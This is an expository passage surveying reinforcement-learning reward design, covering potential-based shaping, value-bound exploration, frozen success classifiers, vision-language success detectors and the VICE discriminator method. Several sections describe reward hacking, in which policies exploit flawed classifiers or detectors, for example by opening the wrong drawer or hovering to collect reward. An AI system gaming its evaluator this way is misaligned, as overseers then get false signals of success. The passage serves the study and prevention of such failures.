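*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why a misleading potential can do so much harm early on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a Q-value, or estimated return, for each action in each state. After each move, it nudges the Q-value of the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

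Wiewiora compared two Q-learners with the same experience, one that receives the shaping reward in addition to the task reward and one that receives only the task reward but starts with Q-values higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. The shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's correction. The second learner's initial values add the same amount, because its discounted estimate for the next state is higher by $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the estimate it is correcting is higher by $\Phi(s)$. The corrections are therefore identical on the first step and, by induction, on every later step. The learners' Q-values always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values makes the same choices for both learners.

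In the corridor, the distance potential amounts to initial value estimates of −2 for the start and −2.24 for its neighbour, whereas the true values are 0.48 and 0.53. If the agent pushes against the wall, the estimate for that action moves from −2 towards $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$. The action now looks better than the others, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will repeat it. Only occasional random moves take the agent further along the route. Until it finds the goal, it receives no task reward, and its updates gradually raise the estimates for everything it has tried to zero. By then the potential no longer influences its choices, and it searches at random again.

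Wiewiora cites earlier work in which a learner whose initial values were too low could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal. If the initial values are too high and moves are predictable, the number is only polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries another. Adding 5 to every potential in the corridor except the goal's would have this effect. Staying at the start would then earn −0.3 and the first correct move −0.51. Both are below the initial estimate of zero, so the agent would soon switch to other actions after trying either one. The final move would earn −3 even though it completes the task, but walking to the goal would still be the best policy.

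In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even a perfect potential can fail if the initial Q-values do not suit it. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the optimal value function as the potential and changed only the initial values. With initial values of 1 or −1, the agent had not found a stable solution after 100,000 steps. With zero, it learned quickly, and the best result came from a value within 0.01 of zero. At 1, every action turns out worse than the agent's estimate, so it has to try them all repeatedly. At −1, almost any action turns out better than estimated, so the agent may repeat the first one it tries.

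One proposed remedy is to shift the potential by a constant, chosen to match the initial values and the usual reward per step. In theory, the shift does not change which policy is best. On a grid where the only reward was for reaching the goal, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The shift was less reliable when each step gave a reward of -1. It then added a large reward for ending an episode anywhere, and in some runs the agent learned to return to the place where a time limit had once cut it off.

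They also derived a limit of smooth potentials. When potentials are negative, a small step in the wrong direction earns a positive reward, because discounting shrinks the next state's more negative potential. From the start of the corridor, any step that increases the distance by less than 0.22 earns a positive reward. The first correct move increases it by 0.24, just above that threshold, so its reward is close to zero.

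Wiewiora concluded that, for a small table of states, the designer might as well set the initial values instead of shaping the reward. This is harder with a neural network, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Shaping is still useful there, but it is no longer exactly equivalent to setting the initial values.

### Using a rough value estimate to shrink the search

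The theorem concerns the policy the agent should end up with and leaves open how long it takes to get there. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, addressed the second problem. They assume that the designer can supply an estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal value function that is correct to within a factor $\beta$:

$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s).$$

UCBVI-Shaped modifies an existing algorithm called UCBVI. UCBVI counts how often each action has led to each next state to build a model of the environment. It adds an exploration bonus that is large for rarely tried actions, computes the value of every state from the model, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The bonus makes these values optimistic, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has good evidence that another is better.

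Without other information, the bonus has to allow for the largest return possible in an episode. UCBVI-Shaped makes two changes:

1. It scales the bonus by $\tilde V$, so that it is smaller and fades sooner where little reward is available.
2. It caps the computed value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

The task reward stays the same, and the bonuses shrink as the counts grow. An imperfect estimate therefore affects how the agent explores but not the policy it eventually learns, as long as the cap is never below the true value.

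The cap can remove whole regions from the search. Suppose the corridor had a dead end to the left of the start. Its first cell would be worth 0.43, since the agent would have to return to the start before walking to the goal. If $\tilde V$ is exactly right but the designer only trusts it to within a factor of 1.2, the cap on that cell is 0.52. Stepping into the cell can be worth at most 0.47, less than the 0.48 for the correct route. Once the agent has learned where the step leads, it never takes that step again and never explores the rest of the dead end. With a factor of 1.3, the step could be worth up to 0.50, so the agent would have to explore the dead end.

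Even the straight-line distance is safe as a cap on a cell's value. No route to the goal is shorter than a straight line, so $0.9^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance to the goal, is never below the cell's true value. But the cap is loose. In the corridor, it would rule out only steps into cells more than 7 units from the goal, so it would not rule out the dead end beside the start.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning speed by regret, the total return the agent loses over $T$ episodes because it has not yet learned the best policy. Their informal result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

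$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\bigl(B\,\log(T/\delta) + \text{Regret}_{\text{UCBVI}}(S_{\text{remain}}, A, T)\bigr).$$

Here $B$ depends on the environment and the quality of $\tilde V$, but not on $T$. The second term is the regret bound for ordinary UCBVI on a smaller problem with the same actions $A$ but only the states $S_{\text{remain}}$ that the estimate does not rule out. This term grows with the square root of $T$. From 10,000 episodes to a million, a square root grows tenfold while a logarithm grows by only half, so the number of remaining states matters most in the long run. If the estimate rules out no states, the formal version gives the ordinary bound.

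The proof requires a finite set of states, rewards between 0 and 1 that the algorithm knows in advance, and episodes in which each state can occur at only one time step. It also requires $V^*(s) \le \beta\tilde V(s)$ for every state $s$. If the designer underestimates the value of a state on the correct route, the cap can be too low, and the agent may then abandon that route.

The researchers tested the algorithm in an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on the left. The goal gave a reward of 1 and everything else gave 0. They made the estimates by multiplying each true value by a random factor, with $\beta$ at 1.5 or 1.9 in the main comparison. UCBVI-Shaped had the lowest regret in most cases. The cap alone usually came second, ahead of the scaled bonus alone and ordinary UCBVI.

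The gain was largest in the double corridor, where the estimate allowed the agent to ignore the right-hand side. It was much smaller in the single corridor, which had no wrong branch to exclude. Estimates with $\beta$ at 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, but much larger errors slowed learning, especially in the corridors. The algorithm did about as well when it set $\beta$ itself during training as when the researchers supplied it, except at the higher values.

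These experiments are a favourable test because the estimates were derived from the correct solution. The errors in the estimates also varied randomly from cell to cell, whereas the error in a straight-line distance is systematic and largest where the wall forces a detour.

### Learning potentials from imperfect data

*Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) addresses where the estimate should come from. It uses a batch of old runs to compute separate upper and lower limits on the value of each state, instead of one estimate and a single factor $\beta$. The limits can be tighter where there are more data. The new agent receives only these limits, not the data behind them. The regret bound depends on the largest gap between the two limits. In small simulated environments, the method clearly reduced regret compared with both UCBVI and the method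 of Gupta and colleagues. But the theory assumes that the old runs had some chance of reaching every state, which is a strong assumption for a task that nobody has yet solved.

Old data can also mislead if the person or program that produced them reacted to something the new agent can't observe. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, illustrate this with a walking robot. At the start of the hallway, being stable is worth 5.5 and being unstable 5.0, so a good potential encourages the robot to steady itself. When they estimated these values from the runs of a demonstrator who could sense the right step size but always chose the wrong one, they got −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. A potential based on these estimates penalises the robot by 19 for becoming stable. Data from a skilled demonstrator gave 10 for both, and so no guidance. More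 data of the same kind would not correct either error.

They compute an upper limit on the value of each state. For actions the demonstrator did not take, they assume the highest possible reward and the best possible next state. If there are several datasets, they keep the lowest limit for each state. They proved that using these limits as the potential gives a learner that explores optimistically a better regret bound than it has without shaping. Such a limit may be too loose to help much, like a cap based on straight-line distance, but it will not understate the value of a good state.

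These guarantees all assume that the agent also receives the true task reward, which eventually corrects for a poor potential. If a success classifier replaces that reward, the classifier's mistakes become part of the task the agent is trying to solve, and the theorem does not protect against them.

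## Using a fixed success classifier as the reward

The simplest way to turn success examples into a reward is to train a classifier once and leave it unchanged while the agent learns:

1. Collect states or images and label each one 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. Train a classifier on them with the cross-entropy loss.
3. Freeze the classifier and run reinforcement learning with a reward computed from its output.

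Robot projects still use this method. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot through the task by remote control and presses a button when it succeeds. Images from those moments are labeled 1 and the rest are labeled 0. For some tasks, the researchers also recorded extra examples of the kind the classifier gets wrong, which a later section covers. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) used a learned success classifier to reward a robot that inserts memory modules and assembles computer parts. The reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

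### Three rewards from one probability

The classifier's output $p$ can serve as the reward without any threshold. Singh and colleagues use its logarithm instead, as does *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning. A third option is the log-odds, $\log p - \log(1-p)$. All three rise with $p$, so they rank states in the same order, but they differ in sign:

| Classifier output | Reward $p$ | Reward $\log p$ | Reward log-odds |
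|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The sign of the reward matters when success ends the episode. Ending the episode is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of 0 at every later step, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a robot can hold a cup just above its coaster, where $p = 0.4$. With $p$ as the reward, holding it there for 100 steps earns

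$$0.4 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 25,$$

while putting the cup down at once earns at most 1. The best policy is to hover.

With $\log p$ as the reward, the same wait gives a return of about −58 and finishing gives almost 0, so the robot hurries to finish. But if failure also ends the episode, the robot may hurry to fail instead. If it needs 50 steps to reach the coaster and $p$ is 0.01 on the way, the trip gives a return of about −182, while knocking the cup off the table on the first step gives −4.6.

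Using the log-odds as the reward can cause both problems. The reward is negative wherever $p$ is below 0.5, which again favours ending the episode early. It is positive above 0.5, so waiting forever at $p = 0.6$ earns about 40, compared with 4.6 for finishing at $p = 0.99$.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this bias in imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's and its output $D$ becomes the reward. Unlike a frozen classifier, this one keeps training, but the sign of the reward has the same effect. In their smallest example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that steps back to state 1 once before finishing collects the reward for the first move twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route scores higher only if the first move earns less than about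 2 per cent of what the last move earns. Under a common reward that is always positive, $-\log(1-D)$, a fully trained classifier gives the first move about 63 per cent of the last move's reward, so the detour scores higher.

With the same reward, a simulated robot arm did not learn to copy the expert even from 600 demonstrations. Its task was to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The bias helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for everything, so the robot earned the same positive reward for every step it stayed up. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any information about the expert. So a good result with a positive reward may owe little to what the classifier has learned.

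Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. A similar correction for a success classifier is to keep giving the agent the final state's reward forever. Finishing at $p = 0.99$ is then worth 99, while hovering forever at $p = 0.4$ is worth 40. Running every episode for a fixed time, whether or not the agent has succeeded, has much the same effect. A threshold of 0.85 also removes the incentive to hover at 0.4, because that state then earns nothing.

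Fu and colleagues interpret the sum of $\log p$ over an episode as the logarithm of the probability that the agent succeeds at every step, provided each step's outcome depends only on that step's state and action. This objective suits a task like balancing. For tasks where the agent needs to succeed only once, they derive a different objective, the probability of at least one success. But this objective can also favour hovering. Ten steps at $p = 0.4$ give a success probability of $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4 per cent. If the 0.4 reflects the classifier's doubt about an unchanging scene, classifying that scene ten times should not raise the probability above 0.4.

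### Rare successes and false positives

All of these rewards assume that a high output means success. Early in training, this can be wrong most of the time even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose one state in 1,000 is a success, and the classifier recognises 99 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures. Among 100,000 states:

| | Number of states | Flagged as success |
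|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 99 |
| Failures | 99,900 | 999 |

The classifier labels 99 per cent of all states correctly, but only 99 of the 1,098 states it flags, or 9 per cent, are real successes. It rewards the other 999 by mistake. For 90 per cent of rewards to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one failure in 9,000.

This calculation describes an agent that visits states at random. Reinforcement learning makes the agent return to states that brought a reward, and most of the first rewards are false. If the agent learns to spend half its time in one wrongly flagged state, the classifier will be wrong about at least half of the states it scores, even though the classifier has not changed. This is classifier exploitation, in which the policy reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as success. Accuracy measured before training does not rule it out, because that accuracy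 applies only to the states in the test set.

Selection has this effect even when the policy does not learn. In the example above, an agent that looks at 100 random states has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a real success and a 63 per cent chance of finding a false one. If it picks the highest-scoring state, looking at more states gives it more chances to find an error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a fixed robot policy that proposed several actions and a scoring program, with errors deliberately added, that chose among them. As the number of candidate actions grew, the scores of the chosen actions drifted away from the scores an accurate program gave them, and performance did not always improve.

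Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot arm that exploited the classifier used as its reward. The arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. After training, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The arm had learned to move in an unusual way that did not appear among the classifier's failure examples.

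### Why the failure examples are never complete

If the designer adds images of the peculiar movement to the failure examples and retrains the classifier, the arm may still find another pose that the examples leave out. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed classifier is safe only if the failure examples cover every part of the state space the robot could reach.

No one can collect such a set. An arm with seven joints has 10 million poses even if each joint has only ten distinguishable positions, without counting the positions of objects. Each camera image in their experiments has 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. A classifier can generalise from far fewer examples than such a set would contain, but nothing ensures that it will be right about images unlike any it was trained on.

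It is also hard to know in advance which failures will matter, because the policy that will produce them has not been trained yet when the user collects the examples. Fu and colleagues took the failures for their fixed classifier from a policy that acted at random. In one task, the simulated four-legged ant had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. Random leg movements probably produce few of the states that a trained ant can reach. With this classifier as the reward, the ant finished 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the goal on average, depending on the objective, so with one objective it ended up farther away than it started.

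Even a thorough set of examples can go out of date. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the lighting in six tasks on two kinds of real robot arm, and a classifier fixed before training then agreed poorly with the people confirming successes. When success ends the episode, a false positive cuts the attempt short and teaches the agent that the state it stopped in is valuable, which also raises its value estimates for earlier states.

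### A sharp classifier is a sparse reward

A classifier can also fail to help without making any mistakes. Suppose it scores the position of a cup by its distance $d$ from the coaster in centimetres, and counts anything within 2 centimetres as success:

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-2)}}.$$

The number $k$ sets how sharply the output falls at the boundary. If every training example lies on the correct side, a larger $k$ always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so training keeps increasing $k$ unless something limits it. At $k = 1$, a cup 5 centimetres away scores 0.05, which still gives the robot some guidance. At $k = 10$, the same cup scores less than one trillionth. Used as the reward, $p$ is then effectively sparse again, and the robot has to reach the coaster by chance.

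Using $\log p$ as the reward keeps more of the slope. At $k = 10$, $\log p$ is about −80 at 10 centimetres and −30 at 5 centimetres, so moving closer still raises the reward. Singh and colleagues describe this as a practical advantage, because $\log p$ often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal. But an image classifier does not measure distance, and they note that a small change in an image can drastically change a neural network's output. In their simulated door-opening task, the fixed classifier did no better than the true sparse reward, and both failed in almost every training run. A later section describes ways to smooth the boundary.

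A smooth boundary may not guide the agent to the goal either. In the U-shaped corridor, a classifier whose scores fell as straight-line distance from the goal increased would create the same local optimum at the start as the distance reward did.

Johannsmeier and Narang use a threshold to make the reward sparse. Their robot can learn from this reward because a person first demonstrates the task and then steps in during training to correct mistakes, so the robot does not have to find its first success by chance.

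### Policies trained against frozen success detectors

Newer projects often replace the small classifier with a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. The model takes a video and a written instruction and predicts whether the robot has completed the task. It needs no success examples for the new task, but as long as it stays frozen, the policy can exploit it in the same way.

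Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only the yes-or-no answers of such a model as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs. In a task of moving a can, the model recognised every completed attempt in a small set of demonstrations, but it also accepted as complete 26.1 per cent of the clips in which the task was unfinished.

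They then had a second model rewrite the instruction to avoid these mistakes. The new wording eliminated the false positives in the demonstrations, but the detector now recognised only 68.8 per cent of the successes. Policies trained with the new wording still did better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 per cent higher than with the original wording.

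This fits the results of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two kinds of error directly. One version of the reward left out some of the states that should have earned one. The other rewarded all of those states but also gave a small one-time reward of 0.1 in other parts of the map. The false rewards harmed learning more, because they teach the agent to go to the wrong place, while a missed success delays learning. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

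Across three game environments, agents with learned rewards scored 41 to 49 per cent below agents that had only an exploration bonus. Agents with neither learned rewards nor the bonus scored 28 per cent below the bonus-only agents, so the learned rewards were worse than no guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

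Exploitation is harder to notice when the policy is also improving at the real task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. The study also counted how often the robot failed at the task but opened the upper drawer.

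| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another frozen model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a real robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, even though Robometer appeared to work well when judged by success rate alone. After training with the true reward, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.0 per cent. Each figure comes from 120 trials. The difference between the rates for the two rewards was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25, so its direction is clearer than its size.

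The problem was not visible in Robometer's overall accuracy. Given one successful run and one failed run, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, barely better than chance. Most failures in the test were runs in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to recognise. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, had found a similar weakness in RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl.

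Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes grow together. Their analysis assumes a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy then multiplies the old probability of each run $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old policy, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Before training, 17 per cent of runs succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14 per cent opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The average for the remaining runs works out at about 0.18. If every run had the average score for its outcome, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise successes to about 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to about 23 per cent. The low-scoring runs would become less common, and wrong-drawer failures would increase along with successes despite scoring slightly lower.

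With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a second version of the drawer task, Robometer scored nearly 21,000 runs, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs had opened the wrong drawer. When Luo and colleagues optimised a simpler policy aggressively against the same scores, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and the success rate fell. Using a threshold did not help either. A published training recipe for Robometer ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6, but 89 per cent of wrong-drawer runs passed this threshold, compared with only 73 per cent of successful ones.

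They propose a check that researchers can run before training. Researchers record runs of the starting policy, label them by outcome, and compare the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and it needs at most 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 episodes for one round of training. But it can only find failures that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss a trick that the robot discovers during training, which may be how the arm in the pushing task came to fool its classifier.

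## Training the classifier on the policy's own states

During training, a robot can find ways to fool the classifier that are missing from data collected beforehand. Variational Inverse Control with Events (VICE), a 2018 method by Fu and colleagues, therefore retrains the classifier throughout learning, labeling the user's examples as successes and the states the current policy visits as failures. If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, that state becomes a failure example in the next round. The drawback is that states where the policy really succeeds are also labeled as failures.

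### Rewards as probabilities of an event

VICE treats completing the task as an event, with $e_t = 1$ if it happens at time $t$, and uses the event's log-probability, $\log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$, as the reward. Of the two objectives in the previous section, ALL is for the event to happen at every time step, and ANY is for it to happen at least once.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the log-probability of meeting the objective from state $s$ onwards after taking action $a$. The matching value of a state combines its actions, $V(s) = \log \int e^{Q(s,a)}\,da$. Under the ALL objective, the event must happen now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

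$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\bigr].$$

Under the ANY objective, the event either happens now, or fails to happen now and happens later:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Bigl(p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0 \mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

In both equations, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states.

Suppose an episode lasts two steps and the agent can choose between two runs. The event has a probability of 0.5 at each step of the first run, and 0.1 then 0.9 in the second. The first run scores higher under the ALL objective, with a probability of 0.25 against 0.09. The second scores higher under the ANY objective, with $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$ against 0.75.

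A simulated arm that threw a block at a target showed the same difference. Fu and colleagues wrote the event probability by hand, so that it fell with distance from the target. With the ALL objective, the arm made a short toss that left the block near the target. With the ANY objective, it tended to throw the block through the target. The average distance was almost the same for ALL (0.59) and ANY (0.61), but the closest distance was smaller for ANY (0.25) than for ALL (0.36). Their second test, with a running robot, is harder to interpret, because the reported closest distance for ALL (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33).

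ALL suits balancing and safety requirements, such as keeping a car from colliding, while ANY suits tasks with a goal to reach. Under a third objective, AT, the event must happen at one chosen time, which suits tasks where only the final arrangement matters.

The objectives also treat early stopping differently. Discounting amounts to stopping the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Stopping early carries no penalty under ALL, as with the $\log p$ reward in the previous section, but it is a loss under ANY because the event can no longer happen.

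The two equations can favour risky actions when outcomes are partly random, because this kind of inference treats lucky outcomes as more likely than they are. For training, Fu and colleagues derived versions that keep the true probabilities of outcomes and work backwards along runs the agent has made. These versions also add $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward at each step, which encourages the policy to vary its actions.

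### The training loop

In most tasks nobody can write down the event probability, so VICE learns it from the examples:

1. The user supplies examples of success. In the original method, each example contains a state and an action.
2. The agent runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
3. A classifier called the discriminator learns to separate the examples, labelled 1, from the recorded behaviour, labelled 0.
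4. The agent computes rewards from the discriminator and improves its policy under the chosen objective.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training adjusts only $p_\theta$, the estimate of the event probability up to a constant factor. The other term, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability with which the current policy chooses the action. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $D/(1-D)$ equals $p_\theta/\pi$, this works out as

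$$\log D(s,a) - \log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is the log-probability of the event plus the bonus for varied actions. A conference reviewer of the paper by Fu and colleagues had objected that the theorems use a single log-probability as the reward while the algorithm uses a difference of two. With this form of discriminator, the two agree.

The policy term also keeps the estimate $p_\theta$ steady when the policy starts choosing an action more often. Suppose $p_\theta$ is 0.1 and the policy chooses the action with probability 0.1, so $D$ is 0.5. If that probability rises to 0.4, negatives with this action become more common and $D$ should fall to 0.2, which it does without any change in $p_\theta$.

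The correction does not cover how often the policy visits the state. Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be how common a state and action are among the examples, and $\rho_\pi(s)$ how often the policy visits the state. With equal numbers of examples and negatives, the best discriminator is $\rho_E(s,a)/(\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s))$, and therefore

$$p_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

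If the policy visits a state three times as often, the state's estimated event probability falls to a third, although the state is no less of a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their derivation ignores changes in the policy's state distribution and that their negative examples are therefore biased. The formula is Bayes' rule with the policy's visits in place of the user's, an unstated assumption that Eysenbach and colleagues criticised.

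### Generative adversarial networks and inverse reinforcement learning

VICE has the same structure as a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images. In such a network, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The two train against each other until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than guess. In VICE, the policy corresponds to the generator and the success examples to the photographs. An image generator can use the discriminator's derivatives to determine how each pixel should change, whereas a policy receives only a number for each state and has to find out by trial and error how to raise it.

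At the equilibrium of this game, the policy's behaviour has the same distribution as the examples, and the discriminator returns 0.5 for both, as Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, explain. The average reward shows why. When the discriminator is at its best, the policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E),$$

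where $\rho_\pi$ now covers states and actions together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the reward is highest when the policy matches the examples.

Matching the examples is a stricter requirement than succeeding. If half of the example photographs show a book in the left slot and half in the right, the equilibrium policy has to use each slot half the time, even if one slot is always nearer. The robot also has to pass through states that no example contains. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that, with a perfect discriminator, this divergence puts an infinite penalty on visiting such a state. Another common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. They suspect that this limit helps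 when the agent cannot reproduce the examples exactly.

The discriminator's formula comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. This problem has many solutions, since any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. The usual approach is to prefer the most varied policy that still matches the expert. In VICE's terms, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert triggers the event at every time step, so the expert has to demonstrate the whole task. Under the ANY and AT objectives, the expert triggers the event only at certain moments, so examples of those moments are enough.

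### Results from 2018

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to move a point through a small maze that it saw only as an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels. The second was the ant task from the previous section. In the third, the agent had to push a cylinder to a goal with a seven-joint arm, using similar images and the arm's joint positions and speeds.

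They compared VICE with the fixed classifier from the previous section and with the true binary reward, which is 1 in a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal under the ALL objective, over five trials:

| Task | Success states supplied | VICE | Fixed classifier | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
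| Ant | 500 | 0.64 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The ANY objective gave similar results for VICE, at 0.23, 0.62 and 0.11.

VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier is clear for the ant and the pusher. It is less certain in the maze, where the results varied by 0.19 for VICE and 0.29 for the fixed classifier, more than the difference between their averages. The true reward gave the best results in the maze, and they varied by only 0.01. The maze was probably small enough for the agent to find the goal by chance, in which case an exact reward is better than an estimate.

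On the other two tasks, VICE did better than the true reward, although the true reward requires a correct label for every state the agent visits. The discriminator must therefore have guided the agent before its first success. In the pusher task, VICE also performed about as well as a hand-engineered reward:

$$r = -0.2\,\lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{arm}}\rVert - \lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{goal}}\rVert.$$

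VICE did so without being given the block's position, which this formula requires. However, the method does not guarantee that the discriminator will provide such guidance, and a later section describes mazes in which VICE got stuck.

The experiments also needed a lot of data. The ant and the pusher trained for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 samples, or 10 million samples, which is impractical on a physical robot. The number of success examples is also impractical, since few users would photograph 10,000 finished arrangements. Singh and colleagues attribute the need for so many examples to overfitting, because the discriminator can memorise a small set. Their version, covered in the next section, needs far fewer examples and samples.

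### When successes count as failures

Many later versions of VICE leave out the policy term and use a discriminator that looks only at the state. The effect of the wrong labels is easiest to calculate for this kind. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of examples and policy states, and a fraction $a$ of the policy states are successes distributed like the examples. For every copy of a success state labelled 1, there are then $a$ copies labelled 0. The best output for that state is

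$$D = \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

At first, when the policy never succeeds, the classifier gives a success a score of 1. The score falls to 0.67 when half of the policy's states are successes, and to 0.5 when all of them are. If $a$ is the fraction of the policy's states that are successes, the log-odds reward for a success is $-\log a$, which falls from 2.3 at $a = 0.1$ to 0.69 at $a = 0.5$ and 0 at $a = 1$.

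The wrong labels do no harm in theory. An ideal discriminator still scores every failure 0, so successes remain the most rewarding states however far their score drops. At $a = 1$ the reward no longer distinguishes between the states the policy visits, but by then the policy has nothing left to improve. An output of 0.5 on both sets of data therefore means learning is complete.

Most tasks never reach that point, because the robot spends part of each episode on the way to the goal. If it takes 30 steps of a 50-step episode to reach the goal and stays there for the rest, $a$ is 0.4 and a success scores 0.71. Old failures also lower $a$ if the negatives come from a replay buffer. If the buffer holds 10,000 early failures and 10,000 recent successes, $a$ is 0.5, even if the current policy always succeeds.

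The falling score makes the agent's value estimates out of date, since the same finished task earns less after each improvement in the policy. The discriminator may also penalise one way of succeeding more than another. If the examples are split evenly between the two book slots from earlier, but all of the policy's states show a book in the left slot, that slot scores $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or 0.33, while the right slot still scores 1. The reward now favours the right slot, and if the policy switches completely, the scores reverse. In theory the policy settles on an even mixture, but in practice it can swing back and forth during training.

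The third problem is overfitting. Once many of the negatives are real successes, the discriminator cannot separate the two sets by whether the task is done. It can still lower its loss by using details unrelated to the task, such as the lighting, or by memorising the examples. New successes then receive low scores even though the training examples still receive high ones.

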